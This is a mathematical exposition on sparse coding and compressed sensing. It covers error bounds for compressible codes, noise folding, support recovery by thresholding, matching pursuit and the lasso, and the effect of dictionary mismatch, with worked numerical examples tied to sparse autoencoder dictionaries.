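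The logarithm comes from a counting argument. We can choose at least (m/4k)^(k/2) sets of k atoms so that any two sets share fewer than half their atoms. Each set gets one code, with equal entries on its atoms and an l1 norm of 1. An instance optimal method must still distinguish these codes after we add to each a tail of l1 norm up to 1/(2C + 2), so each code and its possible tails map to a separate region of signal space. These regions have the same shape and size, and they all lie inside a region of the same shape that is 2C + 3 times as wide. At most (2C + 3)ⁿ of them fit in n dimensions, so n must be at least k·log(m/4k) / (2·log(2C + 3)).

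Instance optimality requires far more dimensions in the l2 norm than in the l1 norm. Cohen and colleagues prove that even for k = 1, the l2 norm requires n ≥ m/C², so the number of dimensions n has to grow in proportion to the number of atoms m. For norms between l1 and l2, the required number of dimensions lies in between.

The reason is that many tiny coefficients can produce the same signal as one large coefficient. The dictionary's null space has at least m − n dimensions. If we project each of the m coordinate vectors onto it, the squared lengths of the projections add up to its dimension, so at least one squared length is 1 − n/m or more. Rescaling that projection shows that some atom equals a combination of the other atoms whose coefficient vector has length at most √(n/(m − n)). With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, this bound is 0.48, so a tail of length at most 0.48, spread over as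 many as 4,095 atoms, gives exactly the same signal as some other atom with coefficient 1.

An instance optimal method has to return the single atom for this signal, because that code is 1-sparse. If the true code was instead the imitation, which has length w, the error is √(1 + w²), while the best 1-term error is at most w. C must therefore be at least √(1 + 1/w²), which is at least √(m/n). The l1 guarantee avoids this problem because the imitation is not small in the l1 norm, which can be as large as 31.

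For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the theorem implies only that C is at least 2.3. That bound alone does not rule out a useful l2 guarantee, but the theorem does rule one out when m/n is in the thousands.

### A tail with 1 percent of the energy

Suppose a code has m = 4,096 entries, of which 40 equal 1 and 4,056 equal 0.01. The large entries have a total squared length of 40, and the small ones have 0.41. The small entries contribute only about 1 percent of the code's squared length, so by this measure the code is almost exactly 40-sparse.

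However, the tail's l1 norm is 40.56. Divided by √40, this is 6.4, slightly more than the length of the large part, 6.3. The constant C is at least 2, so the bound allows an error of 12.8 even without noise. The bound is therefore vacuous, since guessing a code of all zeros without using the signal would give an error of only 6.4.

A better dictionary would not lower the bound much if the signals have 768 dimensions. Applying the robust null space property to the atom and its imitation shows that ρ is at least √k/31, or about 0.21 at k = 40. C is then at least 3.7, and the bound is at least 23. We could also apply the bound at a larger k by treating some of the small entries as active. That lowers t₁/√k but raises the smallest possible ρ, and no choice of k brings the bound below 20.

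We also don't know whether a given dictionary satisfies the property at k = 40. The previous section's restricted isometry threshold for Gaussian dictionaries, used as an approximation, covers only k = 3 at this size.

### Most codes are not the worst code

The imitation code is built from the dictionary, and its coefficients depend on every atom. If we fix a code first and then draw the atoms at random, the code is very unlikely to be an imitation code for those atoms.

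Cohen and colleagues prove this for a method that tries every set of k atoms, fits the coefficients by least squares and keeps the set with the best fit. Let x_S be the large part of the code and x_R the tail. The signal differs from Ax_S by Ax_R, so the argument for noisy sparse codes applies with Ax_R in place of the noise. The distance between the estimate and x_S is therefore at most a constant times ‖Ax_R‖.

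The remaining step is to bound the length of Ax_R. In the worst case, this length is at least √(m/n) times t₂, because every dictionary of unit-length atoms stretches some vector by at least that factor. But if the tail is fixed and the atoms are random, the inner products between atoms largely cancel, so the length is close to t₂. On the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions are then enough to keep the error below a constant times t₂ with high probability. The constant can be arbitrarily close to 3 if n is large enough. With a constant of 3, the error in the example would be at most 1.9, about 30 percent of the code's length.

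Trying every set of atoms is impractical, but Chen and Maleki cite a proof that l1 minimisation gives the same kind of guarantee for Gaussian dictionaries.

Cohen and colleagues show that if the codes come from some probability distribution, a single dictionary can work for all but a small fraction of them. They prove this for a dictionary drawn independently of the codes, but a learned dictionary depends on the training signals and therefore on their codes.

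The tail matters less if we only want to reproduce the signal. Chen and Maleki quote a standard result for the penalised form of l1 minimisation (the lasso) when the measurement noise is Gaussian with variance σ². If the dictionary satisfies a condition related to restricted isometry, then with high probability

‖A(x̂ − x)‖² ≤ min ‖A(u − x)‖² + c·σ²·k·log m,

where c is a constant and the minimum is over all k-sparse codes u. The tail enters only through the part of the signal that k atoms cannot reproduce, and no l1 norm appears. A good reconstruction therefore requires much less than an accurate code.

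### Noise folding

A different approach is to treat the tail as random noise in the code. Arias-Castro and Eldar (2011), in *Noise Folding in Compressed Sensing*, study the model

y = A(x + z) + e,

where x is exactly sparse. The entries of z are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance σ₀², and e is independent measurement noise of variance σ² per dimension. The total noise in the signal is Az + e, and its covariance matrix is σ²I + σ₀²AAᵀ.

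The simplest case is a dictionary that consists of several orthonormal bases side by side, such as sinusoids and wavelets. AAᵀ is then (m/n) times the identity, and the noise in each dimension of the signal has variance

σ² + (m/n)σ₀².

Noise in the code therefore reaches the signal with its variance multiplied by m/n, an effect called noise folding. The total squared length of the noise stays the same on average, but noise from m coordinates is now concentrated in n dimensions. *On the SNR Variability in Noisy Compressed Sensing* (2016) similarly explains the loss by noting that the noise comes from all m coordinates, while the sparse code occupies only k of them.

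In the running example, σ₀² is 0.0001 and m/n is 5.33, so the tail adds a variance of about 0.00053 to each of the 768 dimensions. Suppose we know which 40 entries are large and fit them by least squares. The fit picks up the noise from about 40 dimensions, so its error is √(40 × 0.00053), or about 0.15. If we could read the 40 coefficients directly, each with noise of standard deviation 0.01, the error would be 0.063. Folding therefore multiplies the error by √5.33, or about 2.3.

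The 0.15 error covers only the 40 large coefficients. Setting the other 4,056 to zero contributes an error equal to the length of the tail, 0.64, so the error in the whole code is about 0.65. Nearly all of it comes from small entries that we never tried to estimate.

| Assumption about the tail | Limit or typical error for the whole code |
| --- | --- |
| Any tail with the same l1 norm, uniform bound | at least 20 |
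| Fixed before drawing the dictionary, with constant 3 | 1.9 |
| Random noise, positions of the large entries known | 0.65 |
| A guess of all zeros, for comparison | 6.4 |

For most dictionaries, AAᵀ is not exactly proportional to the identity, so the folded noise is correlated across dimensions. Arias-Castro and Eldar multiply the signal by a matrix that removes the correlation, which also changes the dictionary. They prove that the dictionary's coherence and restricted isometry constants change very little if AAᵀ is close enough to (m/n)I, where m is the number of atoms and n is the dimension. For Gaussian dictionaries, they estimate that the restricted isometry result applies only when m is at least about 20 times n, and the coherence result only when it is at least about 10 times n. Neither result applies to 4,096 Gaussian atoms in 768 dimensions. The multiplication still preserves the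 null space property for noiseless signals, because multiplying by an invertible matrix leaves the null space unchanged.

Receiver designers can choose n, and a smaller n causes more folding. *The Pros and Cons of Compressive Sensing for Wideband Signal Acquisition* (2011) points out that this hurts a compressible signal even more than a sparse signal in noise. With fewer dimensions, a method can recover fewer coefficients, so more of them end up in the tail. Suppose the j-th largest coefficient is j^(−1.5), and halving n also halves the number of recoverable coefficients. The tail's squared length rises fourfold and folds into half as many dimensions, so the noise per dimension rises eightfold.

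### Steep tails and flat tails

The uniform bound is much more useful when the coefficients fall off quickly. Suppose the j-th largest is j^(−p) with p > 1. Summing over the tail gives t₁/√k as about √(2p − 1)/(p − 1) times t₂, for any k. For p = 2 this factor is 1.7, so the l1 bound is not much weaker than the l2 guarantee that no small dictionary can give. Needell and Vershynin note that, for codes of this kind, the bound shrinks as k^(½ − p) and that no method can do fundamentally better.

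For a flat tail, the factor is √((m − k)/k), which is 10 in the running example. The next table compares four codes with 4,096 entries at k = 40. The last two columns are percentages of the code's length. The uniform bound is C times the last column.

| Tail | Share of squared length | t₂ | t₁/√k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat, all entries 0.01 | 1.0% | 10% | 101% |
| Power law, p = 1.05 | 1.0% | 9.9% | 43% |
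| Power law, p = 1.5 | 0.025% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Power law, p = 2 | 0.0005% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The first two codes have the same fraction of their energy in the tail, but the uniform bound is more than twice as large for the flat one. If C is at least 3.7, the bound is vacuous for both. At p = 1.5, the bound stays below the length of the code as long as C is under 24. The fraction of energy in the tail, which people usually report, is therefore not enough to tell whether the bound is useful.

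Codes with independent random coefficients are often not compressible. *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics* (2011) sorts distributions by whether their second and fourth moments are finite. If the variance is finite and there are no exact zeros, the smallest 90 percent of the coefficients hold a fixed share of the squared length, however many coefficients there are. For the Laplace distribution, a common model of sparse coefficients, that share is 40 percent.

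### When a tail behaves like noise

Folding the tail into the noise gives a good estimate if the tail coefficients have mean zero, vary independently of each other and of the large coefficients, and belong to atoms spread evenly over all directions. If the atoms are random, the tail coefficients can be fixed, because their contributions still tend to cancel. But if every sample has the same tail, the resulting error is also the same in every sample, and averaging does not remove it.

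In the running example all tail entries are positive, so the estimate of 0.15 relies on the atoms pointing in unrelated directions. Suppose instead that every atom has an inner product of 0.05 with one common direction. This adds only 0.0025 to the inner product of two atoms, far less than the 0.036 typical of random atoms in 768 dimensions, so it would barely change the coherence. But the tail's contributions along the common direction add up to 40.56 × 0.05, or about 2. Fitting the active atoms by least squares absorbs some of this into their coefficients, raising each of the 40 large coefficients by about 0.09. The error in those coefficients is then about 0.6 instead of 0.15. Subtracting the average signal would help if the tail were the same in every sample, but not if its overall size varied between samples.

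Correlations between particular atoms can cause larger errors. Suppose each active atom is correlated with 100 atoms in the tail, each having an inner product of 0.3 with it and a coefficient of 0.01. Together they raise the active coefficient by 0.3, while independent noise would typically move it by about 0.02. These tail atoms contribute a squared length of only 0.01 per active atom, so the error can't be predicted from the tail's energy either.

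Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that recovery guarantees in neural networks also depend on how the feature values are distributed. Before folding an SAE's weak features into the noise, one would have to check that they are independent of the strong ones. If they are not, the l1 bound still holds when its conditions are met, because it does not assume independence, but it may be too large to be useful for a flat tail.

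## When does noise leave the set of active atoms unchanged?

The bounds so far limit the length of the error x̂ − x, but two codes can be close and still use different atoms. Suppose the true code has entries 1, 1 and 0.05, and the estimate gets the first two right but puts the 0.05 on the wrong atom. The error has length 0.07, about 5 percent of the code's length, yet one of the estimate's three active atoms is wrong. Donoho and colleagues point out that, for this reason, their stability theorems do not guarantee that the estimate uses the right atoms, although scientists habitually treat the terms of a fitted sparse model as dependable.

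A coefficient of 0.05 on the wrong atom hardly matters when compressing or denoising a signal. It matters more when each atom has a meaning, as in an SAE or in statistics, where the atoms are explanatory variables and the support is the list of variables that affect the outcome. An error in the support then means reporting something that is absent or missing something that is present.

An error bound determines the support if the active coefficients are large enough. Suppose every entry of the estimate is within r of the true coefficient. If all active coefficients exceed 2r in magnitude, their estimates exceed r, while the estimates for inactive atoms are at most r. Dropping every entry of magnitude r or less then leaves exactly the active atoms. For the sparsest acceptable code, coefficients above r are enough. That code must be nonzero at all k active positions, and it has at most k nonzero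 entries, so it uses no other atoms.

Some condition on the smallest coefficient is unavoidable, because every algorithm needs more dimensions as that coefficient shrinks relative to the average, as *Resolution Limits of Sparse Coding in High Dimensions* (Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal) shows. How large the smallest coefficient must be depends on the method.

### Simple thresholding

Simple thresholding computes the inner product of y with every atom and keeps the k atoms with the largest absolute values. Let x_min and x_max be the smallest and largest magnitudes among the active coefficients. The inner product for an active atom consists of its own coefficient, interference from the other k − 1 active atoms, and noise. Each interfering atom contributes at most M·x_max, and the noise contributes at most η, so the total is at least

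x_min − (k − 1)M·x_max − η.

An inactive atom has no coefficient of its own, but all k active atoms interfere with it. Its inner product is at most kM·x_max + η. The method therefore finds the right support if

x_min − (2k − 1)M·x_max > 2η.

With M = 0.05 and k = 5, the interference term is 0.45·x_max. If all five coefficients are 1, the method tolerates noise of length up to 0.275. If the weakest is 0.5 and the strongest is 1, the limit drops to 0.025. If the weakest is below 0.45 and the strongest is still 1, there is no guarantee even without noise.

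Thresholding can pick the wrong atom even when the signal has no noise. Suppose four active atoms have coefficient 1 and a fifth has coefficient 0.4. The fifth has inner product −0.05 with each of the other four, and an inactive atom has inner product 0.05 with each of the five. The signal's inner product is then 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 with the fifth atom and 0.05 × 4.4 = 0.22 with the inactive one, so thresholding selects the inactive atom instead of the fifth.

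For random dictionaries, the interference behaves like Gaussian noise. If all active coefficients are 1, its standard deviation is about √(k/n), as Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) note in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*. With k = 40 active atoms among 4,096 in n = 768 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.23. Under this approximation, the 40 largest inner products belong to about 35 active atoms and 5 inactive ones.

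### Matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit gets rid of x_max. Donoho and colleagues' condition, which the second section used for its error bound, is

x_min·(1 − (2k − 1)M) > 2η.

At the first step the method only has to pick some active atom, so it is enough for the one with the largest coefficient to correlate more strongly with the signal than every inactive atom does. This holds if x_max·(1 − (2k − 1)M) > 2η. The method then refits the chosen coefficients by least squares and subtracts the result, which leaves a combination of the same k atoms plus the original noise. The atoms not yet chosen keep their full coefficients, so the largest coefficient in the remainder is still at least x_min, and the method again picks an active atom. This atom must be new, because least squares leaves the remainder perpendicular to every atom already chosen.

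The same condition also ensures that the method stops at the right time. The largest inner product, in absolute value, exceeds η at every step, so the remainder is longer than η until the method has chosen all k atoms. After that, only noise is left and the method stops.

In the example where thresholding failed, matching pursuit finds all five atoms if the noise vector is shorter than 0.11. The strong atoms no longer interfere once the method has subtracted them.

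If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² per dimension, its inner product with a single atom has standard deviation σ, and the largest over all m atoms is around σ√(2 log m). Ben-Haim and colleagues replace η in both conditions with a value slightly larger than this. Their example has 1,024 atoms in 512 dimensions, made of two orthonormal bases, with seven active coefficients between 0.1 and 1. By their formula, matching pursuit finds the correct support with probability at least 0.78 if σ is below about 0.0057. (The paper prints 0.057, ten times what the formula gives.) Noise with σ = 0.0057 has a length of about 0.13, six times what the worst-case condition allows.

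For the same coefficients, simple thresholding has no guarantee at any noise level. In a related simulation with 512 atoms, thresholding's error stopped falling as the noise shrank, while matching pursuit's error approached the oracle's.

Chi and Calderbank (2012), in *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, guarantee recovery for much larger k when the dictionary satisfies what they call the strong coherence property. On the order of k·log m dimensions are then enough for recovery with high probability. Their guarantee also depends on the size of the smallest coefficient relative to the noise, but very little on how the other magnitudes are distributed.

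### Inactive atoms that resemble the active ones

The lasso, the penalised form of l1 minimisation, picks the code that minimises

½‖y − Ax‖² + λ‖x‖₁.

At the minimum, every atom with a nonzero coefficient has an inner product of λ or −λ with the unexplained part of y, and no atom has an inner product larger than λ in absolute value. The lasso therefore always shrinks the coefficients of its chosen atoms and leaves part of their contribution unexplained.

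This leftover can attract inactive atoms even without noise. Suppose the lasso has found the right support with the right signs. To find the inner product of an inactive atom with the leftover, predict that atom from the active ones by least squares, with weights wᵢ. The inner product is λ times the sum of the weights, each multiplied by the sign of the true coefficient. It has to stay below λ, so every inactive atom must satisfy

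|Σ wᵢ·sign(xᵢ)| < 1.

Fuchs derived this condition. Statisticians call it irrepresentability because the active atoms must not predict any inactive atom too well. *Just Relax* (Tropp, 2006) studies the same problem with a stricter test that ignores the signs and requires Σ|wᵢ| < 1. *Sharp Support Recovery from Noisy Random Measurements by L1 minimization* (Dossal, Chabanol and colleagues, 2011) presents both versions. Both conditions hold whenever k < (1 + 1/M)/2, so they cover every case that coherence covers, and many others.

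Suppose two active atoms are perpendicular and an inactive atom has inner product 0.6 with each, so the weights are 0.6 and 0.6. If the true code is (1, −1), the signed sum is 0 and the lasso leaves out the inactive atom, although Tropp's test fails. If the true code is (1, 1), the sum is 1.2 and the condition fails. For λ up to 0.7, the lasso then gives each active atom a coefficient of 1 − 1.43λ and the inactive atom 0.71λ. For λ between 0.7 and 1.2, it uses only the inactive atom.

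So the lasso doesn't find the right support at any λ, even though the signal is noiseless and the three atoms are linearly independent. The code is still stable, since its error is 2.14λ for λ up to 0.7.

*Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery Using ℓ1-Constrained Quadratic Programming* (Wainwright, 2009) proves that if the signed sum exceeds 1 for some inactive atom and the noise is symmetric around zero, the lasso recovers the correct signs and support with probability at most one half, whatever λ is. This is because the noise is as likely to raise that atom's inner product further as to lower it.

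### No false atoms and no missed atoms

Wainwright shows that the lasso selects no false atoms if irrepresentability holds with some margin and λ is large enough relative to the noise. If every active coefficient is also larger than the combined effect of shrinkage and noise, the lasso selects all the active atoms too.

The guarantee against false atoms is of little use alone, because a code of all zeros also satisfies it. The lasso returns that code once λ reaches the largest inner product between y and any atom. The guarantee becomes useful when λ is proportional to the noise. Under the conditions of Tropp's theorem from the second section, the lasso with λ = 2η uses only active atoms. It may miss active atoms with small coefficients, but it finds every one whose coefficient is above 4.22η. Donoho and colleagues prove a similar result for l1 minimisation with a noise tolerance, but the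 tolerance must be set well above the true noise level. In an extreme case, a tolerance that large gives a code of all zeros.

For random dictionaries, irrepresentability depends on the number of dimensions, n. If the k active atoms are nearly perpendicular, shrinkage leaves a residual of length about λ√k. A random inactive atom's inner product with this residual has typical size λ√(k/n), and the largest over m atoms is about λ√(2k·log m/n). This is below λ, as irrepresentability requires, if n > 2k·log m.

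Wainwright proves that this estimate is essentially exact for Gaussian dictionaries. Above 2k·log(m − k) dimensions, the probability of recovering the support tends to one as the problem grows, provided λ is suitable and the coefficients are large enough. Below that number, it tends to zero for every λ. An earlier version of the theorem, in Wainwright (2006), *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, has a threshold k + 1 dimensions higher. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, this higher threshold allows k up to 43, whereas the restricted isometry condition covered only k = 3. The theorem allows more active atoms because it concerns a typical support instead of the worst one.

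Su and colleagues restate the required coefficient size for unit-length atoms as c·σ√(2 log m), where c is an unspecified constant above 1. Without the constant, this is 4.1σ for 4,096 atoms.

Dossal and colleagues give explicit constants for a Gaussian dictionary and any noise vector that doesn't depend on it. They split the room below λ between shrinkage and noise, with a share α for shrinkage. A larger α allows more active atoms but requires a larger λ, namely

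λ = η·√(2 log m/n) / √(1 − α),

and every active coefficient has to be at least 5.5λ. In the 768-dimensional example with α = 1/2, the theorem covers k up to 20 and needs coefficients of about 1.1η. At k = 40 it needs about 5.8η. It holds with a probability that tends to one as n grows.

They also prove that when some coefficients are too small, the lasso with the same λ and the same limit on k still adds no false atoms, and the error of the whole code is at most (2 + √(α/(1 − α)))η. For α = 1/2 this bound is 3η, so the lasso can't miss an atom with a coefficient above 3η.

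### False atoms among strong signals

Su and colleagues studied the case where k is a fixed fraction of m, so that 2k·log m eventually exceeds n. In one experiment they drew 1,000 random atoms in 1,010 dimensions and made 200 of them active with equal coefficients. The noise was weak enough that ordinary least squares almost always ranked all 200 active atoms above the rest. They then gradually lowered λ and recorded the order in which atoms entered the lasso's code.

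Over 100 runs, the first false atom entered after about 32 true ones on average, and always before the lasso had selected 44 percent of the active atoms. By the time the lasso had selected all 200 active atoms, it had also selected at least 22 false ones, and 54 in one run. At that point, 15 percent of the selected atoms were false on average.

Stronger signals don't help, because λ must be comparable to the coefficients when only half of the active atoms have entered. The unexplained parts of all the strong atoms then add up to what Su and colleagues call shrinkage noise, which scales with the signal. They prove that as the problem grows, the share of false atoms cannot fall below a curve that rises with the share of active atoms found. The curve is the same with and without noise, and choosing λ after seeing the data doesn't get below it.

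The l1 penalty causes this failure. If the penalty instead counts nonzero coefficients, and all active coefficients are equal and very large, the method finds nearly all active atoms and the share of false atoms goes to zero. But that method may have to search exponentially many supports.

The effect also appears with quite sparse codes. Su and colleagues took 1,000 atoms in 250 dimensions with k = 18, which just satisfies n > 2k·log m. They set each active coefficient to 2.5σ√(2 log m), or about 9.3σ, well above the noise. By the time the lasso had found all 18 active atoms, 13.4 percent of the atoms it had selected were false, on average over 500 runs. Even without noise, it recovered the support exactly in only 75 percent of runs. Wainwright's threshold describes the limit of large problems, and at this size the lasso still often fails on codes that just satisfy it.

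### Removing false atoms afterwards

One remedy is to run the lasso with a small λ and then drop the small coefficients. In the three-atom example with λ = 0.1, the lasso gives coefficients of 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07, and any cutoff between 0.07 and 0.86 recovers the correct support. This method works without irrepresentability, but it requires a bound r on the error of each coefficient, active coefficients above 2r, and enough knowledge of the noise and the dictionary to compute r.

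Another option is the adaptive lasso, which Dossal and colleagues describe as a two-step method whose second step solves a reweighted l1 problem with weights taken from the first estimate. If each weight is one over the first estimate, the penalty weights in the example are about 1.2 for the active atoms and 14 for the inactive one. The inactive atom's inner product with the leftover is then 1.4λ, far below its new limit of 14λ, so the atom drops out. This works only if the first estimate separates active from inactive atoms. If the first step had used λ = 0.8, it would have given the inactive atom 0.4 and both active atoms zero, and neither remedy could have corrected that.

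The test in *A Simple Test to Check the Optimality of Sparse Signal Approximations* (Gribonval, Figueras i Ventura and Vandergheynst) uses only the computed code and its residual. Suppose M = 0.05, the code has five active atoms, and no atom has an inner product above 0.02 with the residual. If the smallest coefficient is at least 0.31, every other code that is at least as sparse and fits at least as well has the same support. However, the true code may fit the noisy signal less well than the computed one, in which case the test doesn't apply to it.

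For M = 0.05 and k = 5, the following coefficient sizes guarantee the exact support against worst-case noise.

| Method | Smallest active coefficient needed |
| --- | --- |
| Sparsest acceptable code | 2.70η |
| Matching pursuit | 3.64η |
| Lasso with λ = 2η | 4.22η |
| l1 minimisation with tolerance η, then a cutoff at 8.94η | 17.9η |
| Simple thresholding, all coefficients equal | 3.64η |
| Simple thresholding, largest coefficient twice the smallest | 20η |

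### Codes without a gap

If a code has a tail, its support may include every atom, so we ask instead whether a method can find the k largest entries. Dossal and colleagues prove that the lasso does so for Gaussian dictionaries if there is a clear gap between these entries and the tail. The smallest of the k entries must be at least 6.9 times the largest tail entry, and about 23 times for α = 1/2. The k entries must also be large relative to the length of the whole tail vector.

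A code whose magnitudes fall off smoothly has no such gap. If the j-th largest entry is j^(−1.5), the 40th is larger than the 41st by only 4 percent, or 0.00014. An error of half that difference in each coefficient can swap them. Noise can therefore change the set of the 40 largest entries while changing the code very little.

The largest entries are much safer. Suppose each estimated coefficient is within 0.01 of its true value, and we keep the estimates above 0.02. We then always keep the entries whose true values are above 0.03, which are the ten largest, and drop those below 0.01, which are the 22nd onward. The 11 entries in between are in doubt. If the error is half as large, 5 entries are in doubt.

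Tails therefore affect the support and the error bound differently. In the previous section's flat-tail example, 40 entries were 1 and the rest were 0.01. That tail made the uniform error bound vacuous, but the hundredfold gap makes the 40 large entries easy to define. The power law with exponent 1.5 gave a much better error bound but has no natural cutoff.

The number of false atoms also depends partly on the convention for which atoms count as active. Su and colleagues found that their trade-off is mildest when the active coefficients are a mixture of very strong and very weak ones, because selecting a very weak atom still counts as a true discovery. The same selections would count as errors under a cutoff that treats weak atoms as inactive.

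## How much does an error in the dictionary cost the code?

The results so far assume that whoever computes the code has the true dictionary A. With only an approximation B, the model becomes, as in the first section,

y = Bx + (A − B)x + e.

Unlike measurement noise, the extra noise (A − B)x grows in proportion to the code, so a stronger signal doesn't reduce the relative error.

### The size of the extra noise

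The extra noise has length at most d‖x‖₁ if each active atom of A is within a distance d of its counterpart in B. It reaches that length only if all the atom errors add up in the same direction. If the errors are perpendicular to each other, or if the coefficients have independent random signs, the squared lengths add up instead. The typical length is then at most d‖x‖, which is smaller by a factor of √k if there are k equal coefficients.

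Two unit-length atoms with inner product (cosine) c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so a cosine of 0.95 means a distance of 0.32. The table shows the extra noise for 40 active atoms, each with coefficient 1, which gives the code a Euclidean norm of 6.3.

| Cosine between true and assumed atom | Distance | Extra noise, worst case | Extra noise, uncorrelated errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 25 | 4.0 |
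| 0.95 | 0.32 | 12.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 5.7 | 0.89 |
| 0.999 | 0.045 | 1.8 | 0.28 |

The worst case can occur even when the atoms are nearly perpendicular. Suppose each of the 40 active atoms has inner product 0.158 with some direction u, and that the atoms are perpendicular apart from this shared component. Let B contain their mirror images, which have inner product −0.158 with u. Each atom has cosine 0.95 with its mirror image, and any two of these atoms within the same dictionary have an inner product of only 0.025. But the 40 errors all point along u, so their sum has length 12.6, which is more than the signal's length of 8.9. Fitting the signal by least squares with the correct 40 atoms of B gives each a coefficient of −0.013 instead of 1.

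Random errors in the dictionary cause far less error in the code. Suppose the signals have 768 dimensions and each true atom is 0.95 times its counterpart plus a piece of length 0.31 in a random direction. The factor 0.95 lowers every fitted coefficient by 5 percent. The random pieces add up to noise of length 2.0, but only about 40/768 of its squared length falls in the span of the 40 active atoms. If we know the support, the error in the code is about 0.55, or 9 percent of the code's length.

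Finding the support is harder. Among 4,096 atoms, the largest inner product between this noise and an inactive atom is about 0.29. An active atom with a coefficient of 0.2 could therefore be missed in a signal that also contains 40 atoms with coefficient 1, however strong that signal is overall.

The general bounds are much weaker. At δ₂ₖ = 0.2, Cai and Zhang's bound for l1 minimisation limits the error to 4.32 times the noise. For noise of 2.0, the limit is 8.6, which exceeds the code's length. Reducing the limit to 10 percent of that length would require the atoms to match at a cosine of 0.9997, even if their errors were uncorrelated.

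### What a perturbation does to restricted isometry

Herman and Strohmer (2009), in *General Deviants*, studied l1 minimisation with a wrong dictionary. They measure the perturbation B − A by the most it can stretch a sparse vector, divided by the most that A can. Let ν be an upper bound on this ratio for both k-sparse and 2k-sparse vectors. B then stretches a 2k-sparse vector by at most (1 + ν)√(1 + δ₂ₖ), where δ₂ₖ belongs to A. It follows that B's own restricted isometry constant is at most

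δ_B = (1 + δ₂ₖ)(1 + ν)² − 1.

If this is below √2 − 1, about 0.414, and the code is k-sparse, then

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ C·(ν·√((1 + δₖ)/(1 − δₖ))·‖Ax‖ + η),

with C = 4√(1 + δ_B)/(1 − (1 + √2)δ_B). The perturbation therefore adds a term proportional to ν and to the signal's length, and also raises the constant C. In their example with δ₂ₖ = 0.1 and ν = 5 percent, δ_B is 0.213 and C rises from 5.53 to 9.06. Without measurement noise, the error can then be as large as 50 percent of the signal's length.

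In their simulations, the error was about a tenth of that. They drew Gaussian dictionaries of 512 atoms in 128 dimensions and added Gaussian perturbations. For codes with ten nonzero entries, perturbations of 1, 5 and 10 percent gave average relative errors of 0.97, 4.9 and 9.7 percent. This confirms, for random perturbations only, that the error grows linearly with the perturbation.

The theorem does not apply to atoms that match at cosine 0.95, which are off by about 0.32. Its condition fails if even one atom is off by more than 0.19, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.982. Cai and Zhang's weaker condition on δ₂ₖ would raise this limit to 0.31, which is still slightly too low.

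This restriction matters only if we know the constant of A but not that of B. If we know that B has a small constant, we can apply the ordinary bounds to B, with (A − B)x included in the noise. The mismatch then affects only the noise level. However, a small constant for B is no evidence that its codes are right, because rotating or reflecting all the atoms together leaves every constant unchanged. The mirror-image dictionary is an example. (Herman and Strohmer make a similar remark, but their formula applies the rotation to the codes instead of the atoms, which generally does change the constants.)

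For codes with a tail, the theorem also requires t₂ + t₁/√k to be smaller than the length of the large part, by a margin that depends on δₖ. Herman and Strohmer expect the ratio of the first quantity to the second to be around 0.01 or less for reasonably compressible signals. In the earlier example with 40 entries of 1 and 4,056 entries of 0.01, the ratio is 1.11, so the theorem does not apply.

### Frequencies between grid points

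Radar, sonar and spectrum analysis commonly use a dictionary of sinusoids at evenly spaced frequencies, but a signal's actual frequencies almost never fall exactly on that grid. *Sensitivity to Basis Mismatch in Compressed Sensing* (Chi, Scharf and colleagues, 2011) showed how this mismatch can make a sparse signal incompressible.

A sinusoid sampled 1,024 times can be coded in a basis of 1,024 grid frequencies. If its frequency is a tenth of a grid step from the nearest grid point, the atom at that point gets a coefficient of 0.98. The other coefficients contain just 3 percent of the energy, but their l1 norm is about 1.4 because they fall off only in proportion to one over their distance from the true frequency. If the frequency lies halfway between two grid points, the two nearest atoms get 0.64 each. After removing the ten largest coefficients, t₁/√k is still 0.98, almost the l2 norm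 of the whole code. The uniform bound from the third section is then vacuous, even though the signal is a single pure tone.

Chi and colleagues also bound the effect of a mismatch for a general basis. Let the code in the assumed basis be (I + E)x, where x is the true k-sparse code and no entry of E exceeds β in absolute value. The mismatch can then create a tail with an l1 norm of up to (n − k)β‖x‖₁, and some choices of E reach this bound. Take n = 1,024, β = 0.001 and ten coefficients of 1. Each of the other 1,014 coefficients can become 0.01, which gives a flat tail with 1 percent of the energy and an l1 norm of 10.1, about as large as that of the true code. The corresponding atoms in the two bases have a cosine similarity of about 0.9995 in this example.

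Treating the mismatch as noise instead of as a tail can help. In this example, (A − B)x has length 0.32. With a noise tolerance of at least that size and δ₂ₖ = 0.2, Cai and Zhang's bound puts the recovered code within 1.4 of the true code, or 43 percent of the true code's length. The tail bound allows an error of at least 6.4, about twice the true code's length, measured from the code in the wrong basis. But setting the tolerance requires some idea of how large the mismatch is.

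A finer grid can reduce the dictionary error, but it also increases the effect of noise, because neighbouring atoms become almost parallel (at eight times the standard density their cosine is 0.97). Chi and Pezeshki (2014), in *Compressive Parameter Estimation*, describe an experiment with 25 samples of two tones at 0.50 and 0.52 Hz, half the classical resolution limit apart. Most of the error came from bias when the grid was twice as fine as the standard one, and from variance when it was nine times as fine.

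Other methods treat frequency as continuous instead of using a grid. Chi and Pezeshki cite a result that one such method recovers the frequencies exactly from noiseless samples, with high probability, if the frequencies are about four resolution limits apart and the phases are random. These methods rely on a formula that gives the sinusoid for every frequency, and learned atoms generally have no such formula.

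### Estimators that allow for a wrong dictionary

Ordinary l1 minimisation needs a noise tolerance, but the noise from a wrong dictionary depends on the unknown code. Rosenbaum and Tsybakov (2008), in *Sparse recovery under matrix uncertainty*, solve this by letting the tolerance grow with the code. Scale the atoms to length √n, so that their entries have typical size 1, and suppose no entry of B is wrong by more than d. No entry of (A − B)x can then exceed d‖x‖₁. Without measurement noise, their matrix uncertainty selector picks the code with the smallest l1 norm among those for which

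every entry of y − Bx is at most d‖x‖₁ in absolute value.

The true code always meets this condition, whatever the signal's strength. A second version handles measurement noise by limiting the inner products of y − Bx with the atoms instead of the entries of y − Bx.

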